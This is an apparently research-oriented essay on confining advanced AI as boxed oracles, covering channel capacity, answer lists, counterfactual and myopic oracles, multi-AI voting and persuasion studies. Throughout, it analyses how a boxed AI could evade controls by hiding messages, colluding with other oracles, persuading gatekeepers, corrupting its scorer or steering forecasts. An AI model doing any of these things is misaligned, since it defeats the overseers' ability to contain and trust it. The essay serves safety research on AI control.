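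3. *The remaining capacity is smaller than the information in the most harmful fact.* If the damage comes only from leaking a whole database, an ordinary limit may be enough. If it comes from one yes-or-no fact, the limit has to be below one bit.

The capacity condition is even harder to meet when the harmful fact is rare. If 1% of customers have a certain diagnosis, learning whether a particular customer has it provides only about 0.08 bits of information on average, so the channel would have to carry less than that over its whole period of use. Schroeder de Witt concludes that, against a strategic sender, reducing the capacity this far amounts to removing the channel.

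The coordination condition is more promising for some of a box's channels than for others. An AI might be able to vary the computer's power consumption, but it has no partner if nobody outside is trying to decode the variations. The approved answers are different because the box's builders have already given them a meaning. When the AI prints "A", the doctor gives treatment A, so the AI can cause harm without a secret code or an accomplice.

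Coordination also makes channels harder to measure. A tester might pose as the AI's accomplice to find out whether it will send hidden messages. Schroeder de Witt points out that if AI agents can authenticate each other's messages, they will recognise the impostor and the test will fail. He expects greater capability to help both monitors and agents, but not equally. Better monitors mainly reduce how much information gets through, while more capable agents can do more with the information that still does.

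His note is theoretical and reports no experiments. To support its assumptions, he cites evidence that includes studies in which language models settled on the same conventions in coordination games, and preliminary signs that they can hide simple messages in text. He acknowledges that researchers already knew the amount of information leaked can be a poor guide to the harm done. His contribution is to apply this point to confinement, where engineers often treat low capacity as low risk.

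### Why both results are true

The 2^k formula limits the factor by which an AI can multiply the baseline harm, and with few bits that factor is small. This is compatible with Schroeder de Witt's argument that one bit can be enough for a disaster, because when one bit selects a disaster, the baseline is already high.

Suppose a technician opens a valve and floods a building whenever the AI prints 1. Random output would flood the building half the time. One bit can double that probability, so the formula gives a limit of 100%, which is true but rules nothing out. The limit is similarly unhelpful if the doctor is willing to use a third treatment that kills 99% of patients. Picking among the three treatments at random would kill 33% of patients, and the formula triples that to 99%, which a hostile AI can reach by always choosing the third treatment.

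Alvim and colleagues give an example where the same leak is negligible for one purpose and disastrous for another. A computer stores a random 10-bit password for each of 1,000 users, and a program reveals the password of one user chosen at random. Someone trying to guess the entire list has a chance of 1 in 2^10,000 before the leak and 1 in 2^9,990 afterwards. Someone trying to get into any one account has a chance of 1 in 1,024 before the leak and is certain to succeed afterwards. In both cases the leak multiplies the chance of success by 1,024, which counts as ten bits. Alvim and colleagues argue that the difference between the probabilities before and after a leak is often more informative than their ratio.

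A claim that an AI can send "only ten bits" is incomplete without a baseline for each serious harm, which is the probability that random messages would cause that harm in a session. A low baseline is hard to establish by testing. To be 95% confident that random messages cause a harm less than once in a billion sessions, a tester would need about three billion sessions without the harm, with readers who believed every message was real.

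When the limit is only a few bits, people can examine every possible transcript before they run the AI, which they could never do for a page of text. Ten bits allow only 1,024 transcripts, so the readers can decide in advance what they would do after each one, and change the procedure if any would make them open the valve. This gives them the worst case without a baseline or a multiplier, provided they then act as they planned.

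## Restricting the questions, the answers and the reader

Before running an AI, people can examine every possible answer only if its designers keep the answers few and simple. In his 2019 book *Human Compatible*, the computer scientist Stuart Russell argued that if people knew superintelligence was only a decade away, they should build an oracle with no internet access and constrained answers instead of a general-purpose agent. He also warned that an oracle would have a reason to escape, since it could then get more computing power and perhaps control which questions people ask it. The constraints therefore have to hold even if the AI tries to get around them.

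Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom had already analysed many possible constraints in *Thinking inside the box*, and Armstrong went through the main ideas again in *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI*. He called the exercise "generally discouraging", but blamed this on how little anyone had worked on the problem, and thought a few good ideas might achieve a lot.

### Asking only what people can check

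One restriction is to ask the oracle only questions that people could answer themselves, given enough time. People can then check some of its answers thoroughly. They have to pick these at random, after the oracle has answered, because if it could work out which answers they would check, it might be honest only in those. Armstrong thought that checking a thousand answers would give a pretty good estimate of how trustworthy the oracle was, however many questions it had answered.

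Checking a random sample of an oracle's answers estimates its overall error rate. If all 1,000 answers in the sample are right, the checkers can be 95% confident that no more than about three in a thousand of all its answers are wrong. That still allows about 300 wrong answers among 100,000, and a hostile oracle might need only one. If only one of the 100,000 is false, the sample has a 1% chance of including it.

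The restriction also rules out the questions people would most like to ask a superintelligence, the ones nobody else can answer. The remaining questions can still be worth asking, because an oracle might do in a minute what would take a team of engineers a year. But the engineers lose much of that advantage if they have to repeat a large share of the work to check it.

### Shorter answers and no memory

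Armstrong proposed letting an oracle answer only "yes", "no" or "undetermined", which would considerably lengthen the time it needs to manipulate anyone. He also considered letting it give the first three figures of a probability. If that means three decimal places, there are about 1,000 possible values, so each answer carries about ten bits, roughly as much as six of the three-way answers. Armstrong thought this increased the risk, but noted that people might need fewer follow-up questions, which would offset some of the increase.

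Neither format prevents an oracle from influencing people through the content of its answers. Armstrong worried that an oracle could push human development in a particular direction. If a government asks every year whether each line of research is promising, an oracle that can only say yes or no could still determine much of what the country's scientists work on.

Armstrong considered resetting the oracle after each run the most useful of three further measures. A reset prevents only some kinds of long-term plan. An oracle that starts every run from the same saved state may not need to remember its earlier answers if it can work out what it would have said. For example, if it expects that people have already asked it for half of a design, it can choose the other half to fit.

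The second measure is to run the oracle on a simulated computer inside another simulated computer, which Armstrong called adding "fake levels of reality". An oracle that broke out of one level might mistake the next for the real world. He thought this would be useful for a highly technical AI asked highly technical questions. Questions about hospitals or elections would make the disguise much harder to maintain. The third measure is to limit the oracle's inputs, which Armstrong considered the least useful.

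### Choosing from a list that people wrote

Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, restricted the answers more systematically. They assumed that the AI was arbitrarily intelligent and determined to escape. Their *low-bandwidth oracle* can only choose from a list of permitted answers, and its designers have made sure that none of these could lead to its release.

Their simplest list of permitted answers contains only "yes" and "no". For more general answers, they suggested estimating the length of the shortest dangerous message and permitting only shorter ones. That length depends on what readers are willing to do in response. If a technician floods a building whenever the AI prints 1, the shortest dangerous message is one symbol long. Designers who can't be sure of the length are safer with a list of answers that people have written and examined.

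Suppose a water company can replace one of its eight old mains this year. One will burst unless the company replaces it, and the engineers can't tell which. They let an oracle name one of the eight, so its answer carries three bits. They can close any of the mains for the work without cutting off anyone's water.

If the company chose at random, it would pick the wrong main seven times out of eight, so the chance of a burst would be 87.5%. An honest oracle that knows which main is weak would reduce this to zero, while a hostile one would raise it to 100% by naming a sound main. Asking the oracle could lower the risk by 87.5 percentage points and raise it by at most 12.5, so the company has good reason to ask even if it doesn't trust the AI very much.

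Suppose one of the eight mains is the only supply to a hospital. A random choice would cut off the hospital one time in eight, but a hostile oracle can do it every time. This is the factor of eight that three bits allow. Shortening the list doesn't help unless the hospital's main comes off it. If only that main and one other are left, the oracle's answer carries one bit, but the oracle can still cut off the hospital every time. Removing only the hospital's main keeps the hospital safe, even though an answer chosen from the other seven carries 2.8 bits.

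The list is therefore safe only if the company could accept acting on any option on it, including the worst. A short list helps mainly because people can examine it properly. Suppose the engineers have a 1% chance of wrongly approving any one main, and their mistakes are independent. A list of eight then has about an 8% chance of containing at least one dangerous main. A list of 1,000 almost certainly contains one, and an oracle that understands the pipes better than the engineers can find it.

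The program that enforces the list can be very simple. It accepts a whole number from 1 to 8, and if it receives anything else, it prints 1. Armstrong preferred "dumb" precautions in physical security too, because an AI without limbs might hack an advanced lock but couldn't kick down a wall. An AI might also hack a program that reads free text and judges whether it is safe.

Two options can also be acceptable separately but dangerous together. If two of the mains supply the hospital, the company can close either one but not both. Armstrong and O'Rourke described the same problem for two oracles that each supply half of a ten-bit answer. The designers might be confident that every five-bit message is safe, but two such messages could form a dangerous ten-bit message. A single oracle could also split a dangerous message across several answers if it cared about its reward over several questions,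 so its reward should depend only on its next answer.

The proposed solution is to verify each answer, and settle its reward, before asking the next question. The water company could finish one repair and reopen the main before asking which to replace next. If it wanted to close two mains at once, its engineers would have to approve 28 possible pairs instead of eight single mains. Some answers can't be split up this way, because nobody can tell whether the first half is right until they see the second.

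### Questions that suit a list

The same list can serve for very different questions, depending on how people reward the oracle. Armstrong and O'Rourke gave the example of predicting which company's shares will do best over the next week. With eight companies on the list, their formula gives a reward of

R = (8 − rank) / 7

The oracle earns 1 for naming the company that does best, 6/7 for the second best and 0 for the worst. But investors may buy shares in the company it names, which can make the prediction come true.

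Armstrong and O'Rourke therefore recommended questions that are *top answer preserving*, which means that the best answer is the same whether or not the oracle gives an answer. They considered the worst questions to be those where an oracle can make an unlikely outcome likely by naming it. Suppose people ask which of eight banks will fail this month and publish the answer. Customers might rush to withdraw their money from whichever bank the oracle names and cause it to fail. None of the eight possible answers is safe to publish, even though each is only the name of a bank.

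Some answers are hard to reward because nobody finds out whether they were right. Once the company has replaced a main, it can't observe whether the old one would have burst. Armstrong and O'Rourke discussed a similar problem with choosing research projects. They suggested funding both the project the oracle recommends and one chosen at random, and rewarding the oracle for how much better its choice turns out. The water company could likewise replace a second main, chosen at random, and compare the corrosion in the two old pipes.

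The people making the comparison can rely entirely on their own judgement, so the method works for many questions that nobody can define precisely. However, Armstrong and O'Rourke noted that the oracle must be smart and know enough about people to predict how they will react. That knowledge conflicts with keeping the oracle ignorant of the outside world, and also lets it choose whatever will impress the judges.

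### Comparing several oracles

Bostrom suggested another check in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. People could build several oracles with slightly different code and information, and have a simple program show their answer only if they all agree. He claimed only that this would slightly reduce the risk of manipulation. Armstrong pointed out that a lie would work only if every oracle told the same one. He thought this unlikely if the oracles were quite different and didn't know each other's goals.

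The chance that hostile oracles agree on a false answer depends on how many false answers there are. Seven of the eight mains on the list are wrong answers. Two hostile oracles choosing among those seven at random agree one time in seven, and three agree one time in 49. A yes-or-no question has only one false answer, so hostile oracles that lie always agree. Comparing oracles is therefore least useful for the shortest answers, which are the easiest to make safe in other ways. It is also hard to apply to long answers, because two honest oracles will rarely write the same page, and a simple program can't tell whether two different pages mean the same thing.

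Hostile oracles also don't need to choose at random. If they all want the same outcome, and one false answer would bring it about, each has a reason to give that answer, so they don't need to exchange messages. Oracles with different goals might also converge on the same false answer if each can predict what the others will do. That is easiest when they share most of their code, as they would if their builders made only slight changes to one design.

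A single hostile oracle can still block any true answer by disagreeing with it, even though it can't get a false answer past the others. If the engineers leave a main alone whenever the oracles disagree, the hostile oracle can prevent whichever repairs it chooses.

### Boxed AIs that judge each other

*Aligning Artificial Superintelligence via a Multi-Box Protocol* (Negozio, 2025) takes the comparison of AIs much further. It proposes that people put many very different superintelligences in separate boxes and receive no answers from any of them. Each AI can submit a proof that it is *aligned*, meaning that it has the goals people would want it to have. An external monitor attaches a description of the AI's hardware and software, and the AI can't edit this description. The other AIs judge the proof without seeing each other's verdicts. They also vote on whether an AI may modify itself. An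 AI gets out if it has built up a good reputation for its own judgements and several other reputable AIs have accepted its proof.

Because no person checks these judgements, the protocol finds the largest group of AIs that usually agree with one another and treats that group's majority vote as the truth. Negozio compares this to questioning students who say they missed an exam because of a flat tyre. If the professor separates them and asks each one which tyre it was, they will probably give different answers if they are lying.

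Negozio proves that the honest AIs will almost certainly form this group, given two assumptions. The first is that honest AIs make independent mistakes and are right more often than not. If each is wrong 10% of the time, two of them agree on 82% of items, because they are both right on 81% and both wrong on 1%. The second is that any pair with a dishonest member agrees only half the time, as if by chance. With ten AIs and 500 items to judge, the formula gives at least a 99.6% chance of identifying the honest group, if the protocol allows for random variation of ten percentage points in each pair's rate of agreement.

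The assumption about dishonest AIs is hard to defend. Every verdict is yes or no, so AIs that always give the wrong verdict always agree with each other. If six out of ten do this, they form the largest group, and the protocol treats their verdicts as the truth. A more careful AI could judge 499 items honestly and lie only about the proof that would release a dangerous AI. It would agree with the honest AIs on nearly every item and so belong to their group.

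Negozio argues that isolated AIs can't coordinate on a false definition of alignment, because there are infinitely many false definitions and only one true one. That may be right about definitions, but AIs don't need to share one to approve the same proofs. They could all follow an obvious rule such as "accept every proof", and the protocol assumes that they all want to get out.

The AIs could also hide messages in their submissions. The protocol shuts down any AI caught doing this and gives a very large reputation reward to the AI that reports it. An accomplice could still read a hidden message and not report it, although Negozio argues that nobody receives a message that goes undetected. The initial AIs also must not have free use of a large memory, because they might use it to simulate each other and copy each other's votes.

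Negozio acknowledges that the protocol includes no physical design for the boxes and no method for making the superintelligences or ensuring that they differ enough. The protocol would need a great deal of computing power, and keeping many boxed superintelligences raises the total risk that at least one escapes. If each of ten boxes has an independent 1% chance of failing, the chance that at least one fails is nearly 10%. People also get no benefit from any of the AIs until one leaves its box, so the protocol is a way to decide which AI to release and can't make a boxed AI useful.

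### Yudkowsky's role-plays

An AI that can answer only with a number from 1 to 8 has almost no opportunity to persuade anyone, whereas a box that permits free text gives it a great deal and so depends heavily on its readers. Armstrong considered social engineering the fastest way for an oracle to gain power, and wrote that even genuine altruism would not protect the staff against it. He also worried that an economy might come to rely on an oracle so much that nobody would dare to turn it off, whatever it did, a risk that careful staff selection does not address.

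Part of Armstrong's evidence came from role-plays in which Yudkowsky played the boxed AI. His opponent, the gatekeeper, could let the AI out by granting it full access to the outside world, but would receive $10 for keeping it in. According to Armstrong, Yudkowsky got out in three of five games using only argument. Yudkowsky published the results but kept the conversations secret.

If the reports are accurate, the games refute the claim that nobody would open a box because of words on a screen, but they give very little idea of how often it would happen. Even if the five games were independent trials with the same odds, three wins would be consistent with any success rate from about 15% to 95%. The same person also played the AI every time, and he may have been unusually good at it or unusually motivated.

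The stakes were also much lower than with a real AI, since a gatekeeper who gave in lost $10 and endangered nobody. Without seeing the conversations, outsiders can't tell whether the gatekeepers gave in for a reason that would also apply to a real AI or for one that made sense only in a game. Armstrong argued that a real oracle should be much more skilled than one human being, which is plausible for a superintelligence. But two of the five gatekeepers kept the box shut, and a real gatekeeper would have far better reasons to do so.

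### What experiments on persuasion have measured

Researchers have since measured how persuasive AI is, using large samples and publishing their data. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments run between October 2025 and May 2026, with 6,923 participants and 18,978 text conversations. In three of them, participants rated their agreement with a British policy position from 0 to 100, discussed it with an AI or a human persuader, and then rated their agreement again. A control group chatted with an AI about something unrelated to politics.

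The AIs, which included versions of Claude, ChatGPT, Grok and Gemini, moved opinions by about 13 points more than the control conversations did. The table compares the AIs with four groups of people, who had cash incentives to do well.

| Human persuaders | Number of persuaders | Shift compared with the control group | AI's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 132 | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
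| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 87 | 7.2 points | 5.6 points |
| Elite debaters, including four world champions | 56 | 8.3 points | 4.6 points |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 points | 5.9 points |

The debaters had chosen the issues themselves and spent about eight paid hours researching them. Hackenburg and colleagues then gave 43 of the debaters another eight hours of coaching, with a tool that let them practise against the AI and see what it would have written in their place. The AI's lead over the debaters, measured within a single experiment each time, fell from 6.0 points before the coaching to 4.1 points afterwards.

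The fourth experiment measured behaviour. After talking to an AI or to a canvasser from a firm that had raised money for Save the Children for years, participants could give the charity any part of a £1 bonus. The canvassers increased the average donation by 6.6 pence compared with the control group, and the AI increased it by 21.3 pence.

The AI lost its lead over the coached debaters when Hackenburg and colleagues held it to roughly the debaters' message length and reply speed, a result that bears directly on the design of a box. Without those limits, the AI normally wrote 294 words per message and replied in under a second, while the debaters wrote 54 words and took about a minute and a half. The researchers concluded that the AI's lead had come mainly from how much information it could deliver in a conversation.

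Limiting the length and speed of messages may therefore remove an AI's advantage over skilled people, but it doesn't make the AI harmless. The coached debaters still moved opinions by nearly ten points. A 50-word message also carries far more than 30 bits, and at 30 bits the limit on a once-in-a-billion harm already rules nothing out.

### How a warned reader differs

People guarding a box should be harder to persuade than the participants in these experiments. The participants did not know whether they were talking to an AI, and nobody had warned them that their partner might be hostile. They were giving an opinion on a policy or deciding what to do with £1. A gatekeeper knows what is in the box and has promised not to release it. Hackenburg and colleagues cite research in which labelling messages as AI-generated did not make them less persuasive, but such a label is much weaker than a warning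 that the writer may be trying to cause a catastrophe.

An AI trying to escape would also have to move one person a long way, whereas canvassers and debaters succeed by moving many people a little. An average shift of 13 points in opinion doesn't show how many people would break an important rule. The participants who began by opposing a position are a somewhat closer comparison, because the AI had to change their minds. After talking to an AI, 48% of them supported the position, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to the human persuaders.

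Other differences make the gatekeeper's position worse. The typical policy conversation lasted 14 minutes, while gatekeepers might talk to a far more capable AI for years, and it would need to persuade only one of them, once. Expertise may not help much, since the AI's lead was 5.4 points among participants who knew more about the issue and 7.0 among those who knew less.

Readers also can't rely on their sense that something is wrong. Hackenburg and colleagues found almost no relationship between a persuader's share of inaccurate claims and participants' sense that the persuader had lied or made things up. A reader who must act on free text should therefore check its claims against other sources, even those that seem obviously true.

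Builders can make the box depend less on any one reader's resistance. If any of ten staff members can open it, and each has an independent 5% chance of giving in, the chance that somebody opens it is about 40%. If two particular people must both agree, the chance is 0.25%. But their decisions are hardly independent if they read the same persuasive text, so the second person should never see the AI's messages.

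A compulsory delay might also help. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again five to ten months after the policy conversations, the AI's effect on those who replied had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. Its effect on donations was no longer detectable after about four and a half months. If persuasion wears off similarly in gatekeepers, requiring them to go months without talking to the AI before they can open the box would remove much of its influence on that decision. Any conversation during the wait could renew the effect.

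## Removing the incentive to use the channel

A short list of approved answers protects people even from an AI whose goal is to harm them, but nobody can list every possible battery design or economic forecast. Some researchers have therefore tried to make freer answers safe by designing the AI's rewards so that it gains nothing from misusing its channel to readers.

An AI in this position doesn't have zero power in any of the four senses. Its answers still affect the outside world, and it may know exactly how. Its builders claim only that it has no reason to use that knowledge. This is a claim about the AI's goals, so nobody can confirm it by inspecting the walls of the box or the list of channels.

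### Why an accurate forecaster may want to steer

The usual way to reward an oracle for accuracy is a *scoring rule*, which turns a forecast and the eventual result into a score. One common rule penalizes the squared error. For an oracle that gives a bank a 30% chance of failing, the penalty is 0.3², or 0.09, if the bank survives and 0.7², or 0.49, if it fails. An oracle that can't influence the bank gets the lowest average penalty only by reporting the probability it believes. Scoring rules with this property are called *strictly proper*.

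The property can disappear when people act on the forecast. Suppose depositors read the oracle's forecast r before deciding whether to withdraw their money, and the bank then fails with probability 0.2 + 0.6r.

| Forecast | True chance of failure | Average penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 0.2 | 0.32 | 0.232 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 0.8 | 0.68 | 0.232 |
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.20 |

A forecast of 0.5 is the only one that stays correct after people read it, but it has the highest average penalty. An oracle that minimises its penalty will forecast that the bank is certain to survive or certain to fail, and both forecasts are false.

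This result follows from the two parts of the penalty. One is the squared gap between the forecast and the true chance p. The other is p(1 − p), which measures how unpredictable the outcome is. With a forecast of 0.5, p is also 0.5, so the penalty is 0 + 0.25 = 0.25. With a forecast of 0, p is 0.2, so the penalty is 0.04 + 0.16 = 0.20. The less accurate forecast gives the oracle a lower penalty because it makes the bank's fate easier to predict.

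The two extreme forecasts score equally here, so the oracle's objective does not favor a bank that fails 20% of the time over one that fails 80% of the time. If the probability of failure were 0.2 + 0.61r instead, the penalty for forecasting certain failure would be 0.19, while the penalty for forecasting certain survival would still be 0.20. The oracle would then forecast certain failure, and the bank would fail 81% of the time. This could happen even if the oracle were optimizing only its score, with no goal of harming the bank or escaping.

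A different scoring rule doesn't necessarily help. The logarithmic rule, which developers use to train language models, penalizes confident mistakes much more severely, so the oracle avoids extreme forecasts. In the original example, its highest-scoring forecasts are about 16.5% and 83.5%, but the true chances are about 30% and 70%.

Real people sometimes make a prediction come true. *Faith in AI can narrow the futures individuals consider* (2026) reports an experiment in which 201 people played five rounds of a game while an AI predicted whether they would take one box or two. The AI's accuracy rose significantly over the rounds when it predicted two boxes every time, because the players changed their behaviour, but stayed about the same when it predicted one box every time. Anyone who saw only the results for the two-box predictions might have concluded that the AI was good at predicting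 people.

### What better scoring can fix

A forecast is self-consistent if it is still correct after people have read it. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) proves that for every strictly proper scoring rule, there are situations where exactly one forecast is self-consistent but another scores better. It also proves that if people's reaction to forecasts is drawn at random from a broad class of smooth functions, the best-scoring forecast is almost never self-consistent.

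They also proved that, for a yes-or-no event and the squared-error rule, the gap between the forecast and the true chance is at most half the strength of the forecast's influence. In the bank example that strength is 0.6, so the gap can't exceed 30 percentage points, and the actual gap is 20. With a different scoring rule, the gap for yes-or-no events can be made as small as anyone likes.

Under that rule, the stakes vary enormously with the probability, and Oesterheld and colleagues proved that this is unavoidable. A human forecaster might earn millions of dollars for accuracy near 2/3 and a few cents for accuracy near 1/2. An AI trained this way might become much worse at forecasting in the range where little is at stake. With three or more possible outcomes, no proper scoring rule can make the gap arbitrarily small.

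Even a perfectly honest oracle can have a choice of forecasts. In Oesterheld and colleagues' bank example, depositors' reactions make forecasts of 10%, 60% and 90% all self-consistent. The paper's near-honest scoring rule would still favour either the lowest or the highest, so the oracle would determine whether the bank was probably safe or likely to fail, without saying anything false.

One way to avoid this incentive is to train the oracle on the results of its earlier forecasts and never reward it for the effect of the next one. If an oracle first gives the bank in the table a 20% chance of failing, 32% of such banks fail. It then forecasts 32%, and about 39% fail. The forecasts approach 50%, where they stop changing. In the example with three self-consistent forecasts, an oracle that starts slightly below 60% ends up at 10%, and one that starts slightly above ends up at 90%. The starting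 forecast then determines how likely the bank is to fail, but the oracle isn't choosing the outcome to improve its score.

An AI might learn to steer even if nobody deliberately rewards steering. *Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2024) lists four ways this could happen. The AI might search through possible forecasts and compare the scores it expects from each. Competition between companies might favour oracles whose forecasts come true, for whatever reason. An AI trained only on historical data, which its forecasts could not affect, might start steering once it realises people are reading its answers. And developers might switch to a training method that doesn't work by gradual correction.

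### Forecasts for each possible decision

Asking for a separate forecast for each possible decision removes part of the problem. A government could ask how likely the bank is to survive under rescue plan A and how likely under plan B. If the forecasts affect the bank only through the choice of plan, each question has a single right answer. Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij (2025), in *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions*, proved that this condition is essential when we know only which things can influence which. If depositors also read the forecasts and panic, specifying the plan no longer guarantees a single right answer.

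The oracle now has a different reason to lie. Suppose plan A would save the bank half the time and plan B only a quarter of the time. If the oracle reports this honestly, the government picks A, and the oracle's average penalty, measured as squared error, is 0.25. If it forecasts B correctly but claims that A would work only 20% of the time, the government picks B and the average penalty falls to about 0.19. The government never discovers the lie because it never tries A. Boeken and colleagues adapted these numbers from earlier work by Othman and Sandholm, and proved that no ordinary scoring rule prevents such behaviour for every way people might respond to the forecasts.

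They found two ways around the difficulty. People can reward the oracle mainly for how well things turn out for them, with a small bonus for accuracy, but they then have to specify what they want. They can also estimate how unpredictable the outcomes were and subtract that from the penalty, leaving only the gap between forecast and truth. This requires at least two results for each option people take, so it suits a policy for hundreds of small banks much better than the rescue of one large one. An earlier paper, *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (2022), relied instead on audits that could reveal a misreport, for instance by obtaining a financial institution's documents, but an AI's beliefs are much harder to audit.

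Hudson's solution uses two or more oracles in a *zero-sum* contest, where one oracle's gain is another's loss. Each oracle's score is its own accuracy minus the average accuracy of the others. An oracle then gains nothing by steering the government towards a predictable plan, because its rivals' forecasts improve just as much. If one oracle falsely gives plan A a 20% chance of working and another truthfully gives it 50%, a government that goes by the more favourable forecast for each plan will choose A. The dishonest oracle's average penalty for inaccuracy is then 0.34 and the honest oracle's is 0.25, so the dishonest one loses. An oracle that exaggerates the prospects of B also loses when the government tries B.

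Hudson's main proof assumes that every oracle knows the true probabilities and cares only about its score. Experiments in a toy environment supported the idea, and the zero-sum contest could even remove steering that a model had already learned. But the contest does not address oracles that share some other goal, such as getting out of the box.

### The counterfactual oracle

Armstrong and O'Rourke proposed a more direct remedy alongside their low-bandwidth oracle. Their *counterfactual oracle* can earn a reward only for answers that nobody reads. It works as follows:

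1. People ask a question that a program will later be able to check, such as whether the bank will fail this month.
2. The oracle writes its answer, which nobody sees yet.
3. A random device decides whether to withhold the answer, which it does with a small probability. Armstrong and O'Rourke call this an *erasure*.
4. If there is no erasure, the oracle gets a reward of zero and the operators switch it off. Only then do people read the answer.
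5. If there is an erasure, no person ever reads the answer. An automatic system stores it, waits to see what happens to the bank, and rewards the oracle for accuracy.

The reward is R = I × S(F, o), where o is the oracle's answer, F is what happens, S is a proper scoring rule, and I is 1 if the answer is erased and 0 otherwise. The oracle's best answer is therefore the expected value of F *given that nobody reads the answer*. An unread answer can't influence the bank, so the oracle can't improve its score by making the world more predictable.

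If the bank fails with probability 0.2 when no forecast appears, the counterfactual oracle reports 0.2. When people read this, the chance of failure rises to 0.2 + 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.32. The forecast is then 12 percentage points too low, but the oracle had no incentive to choose it for its effect on the bank.

Armstrong and O'Rourke observed the same kind of error in an experiment with a small neural network that predicted the profits of 26 fictional companies. Publishing a prediction changed the company's profit to 70% of what it would otherwise have been, plus 60% of the prediction. A company that would have earned 6 thus earned 7.8 if the published prediction was 6. During training, the error fell to zero on unread predictions but not on published ones.

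People sometimes want a prediction so that they can prevent what it describes. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) gives the example of asking an oracle to identify future risks. If an oracle warns that a river will flood a town, the town can raise its flood wall and prevent the flood. An oracle rewarded for accurate published forecasts would therefore have an incentive to withhold the warning or word it so that nobody acted on it. The counterfactual oracle gives the warning because it forecasts what would happen if nobody heard it.

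*Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles Via Lattice Theory* (Heitzig, 2026) raises a strong objection to using these answers more generally, which is that anyone who reads the answer knows its premise is false. A depositor wants to know how safe the bank is now that the forecast is public, but the 20% figure is for a world in which the forecast was not published.

Heitzig would rather have the oracle forecast the world in which people do read its answer, but without letting it choose among self-consistent forecasts. It would report a range determined by a fixed mathematical rule. The range runs from the chance if nobody reads anything to the self-consistent forecast that people would reach by repeatedly updating from there. This holds when higher forecasts never lower the true chance and the reaction to a range always falls within the span of reactions to the single numbers in it. For the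 bank in the table, the answer would be "between 20% and 50%".

People would still react to the range, which Heitzig accepts because people consult an oracle to act on what it tells them. But the rule needs an internal model that honestly predicts how people would react to many possible reports. Only the report the oracle actually gives is tested against events, and Heitzig lists this as an open problem.

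### What the counterfactual oracle depends on

The oracle must care only about its reward within the episode. If it also wants people to read more of its answers next year, or to build it a larger computer, it has a reason to write persuasive answers even though persuasion brings no reward within the episode.

The erasure must also be secure, because anyone who reads a withheld answer restores the influence that the design was supposed to exclude. The random device should act after the oracle has answered. If the oracle could predict that people would read a particular answer, its expected reward for that answer would be zero, and it would have no incentive to be accurate. The automatic scoring system must also resist attack, since it is now the oracle's only source of reward, and an answer that corrupted it could earn more reward than a correct one.

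People must also do without any answer that is withheld. Armstrong and O'Rourke warn against asking a second oracle the same question after an erasure, because the first oracle might expect this and forecast a world in which people read the second answer. If the second oracle's answer is 0.2, the first oracle's best answer is 0.32, the true chance once people have read 0.2.

Two identical copies create a worse problem if each expects the other to give the same answer. When the device withholds one copy's answer, people nearly always read the same number from the other copy. The bank reacts to that number, so the penalties are again those in the table. Both copies do best by saying 0 or by saying 1, just like the original oracle. Copies that run at different times could also help one another, for example by persuading readers to make later questions easier. The design assumes that they won't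 cooperate this way.

The drawbacks depend on how often the device withholds an answer. At a rate of 1%, people lose one answer in every 100, possibly including the flood warning. The oracle also gets feedback only on the withheld answers, so 1,000 scored answers require about 100,000 questions. Waiting for real events slows feedback further. A question about whether a medical treatment works is useful only if somebody tests the treatment after an erasure, so that the system can score the answer.

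Withholding fewer answers reduces these drawbacks but makes the design more fragile. Suppose an accurate answer earns a reward of 1 if there is an erasure. A manipulative answer earns nothing then, but if people read it, there is a small chance q that they will somehow give the oracle a reward of 1 anyway. At an erasure rate of 1%, manipulation has the higher expected reward if q is above about 1%. If the device withheld only one answer in a million, q would only have to exceed about one in a million.

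*Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* proposes a variant in which answers are erased only in the imagined world that the AI uses for planning, so people could read every answer. Its safety depends on whether the AI plans with the imagined world its builders gave it, whereas the original version at least tests some answers in reality.

The counterfactual oracle can also do harm without any incentive to do so. The reward scheme removes a reason to search for harmful answers but does not block them, so if the most accurate answer happens to contain dangerous information, the oracle will give it.

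### Boxed myopic AI: a sealed room and a short horizon

*Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2019) proposes a *boxed myopic AI*. "Myopic" means that the AI tries to maximise its reward only for the current episode. The AI shares a sealed room with a human operator, who reads its messages, replies, and gives it rewards. To leave the room, the operator has to open the door, which ends the episode.

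This order of events makes power over the outside world useless to the AI. Even if it persuaded the operator to build it a thousand computers, the operator couldn't start until the door opened, and by then the AI would have received all the reward it cares about. Unlike the counterfactual oracle, this AI can earn a reward for answers that people read. The operator can judge an essay or a proof on the spot, so the method isn't limited to questions that a program can check.

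The AI still has to learn that outside events don't affect its reward, and its experience alone can't teach it this. Suppose it considers whether its reward is the number the operator types in the room or the number that will appear in an archive outside the building next year. If the archive has always copied the operator's numbers correctly, both explanations fit everything the AI has seen. An AI that believed the second would have an incentive to control the archive, and might try to recruit the operator to help.

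Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter dealt with this by making the AI favour explanations that need less computer memory. An explanation that covers only events in the room can treat the outside world as fixed facts that the operator remembers. One that includes the archive must also model how the outside world changes in response to the AI's messages, which should take more memory. If each additional unit of memory halves an explanation's initial weight, an explanation that needs 30 more units than another starts with about a billionth of the other's weight, and keeps that disadvantage as long as both make the same predictions.

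Their theorem depends on a formal version of this assumption about memory. If the assumption is true and the penalty on memory is severe enough, the AI will eventually settle on explanations in which outside events don't affect its reward, with a probability as close to 1 as the designers choose. It then has no incentive to shape the outside world. Their later version, *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory* (2021), also proves that the AI eventually earns at least as much reward as a human mentor would, while relying on the mentor less and less often. The paper tests the memory assumption empirically too, though nobody could yet test it on an AI that models the outside world in detail.

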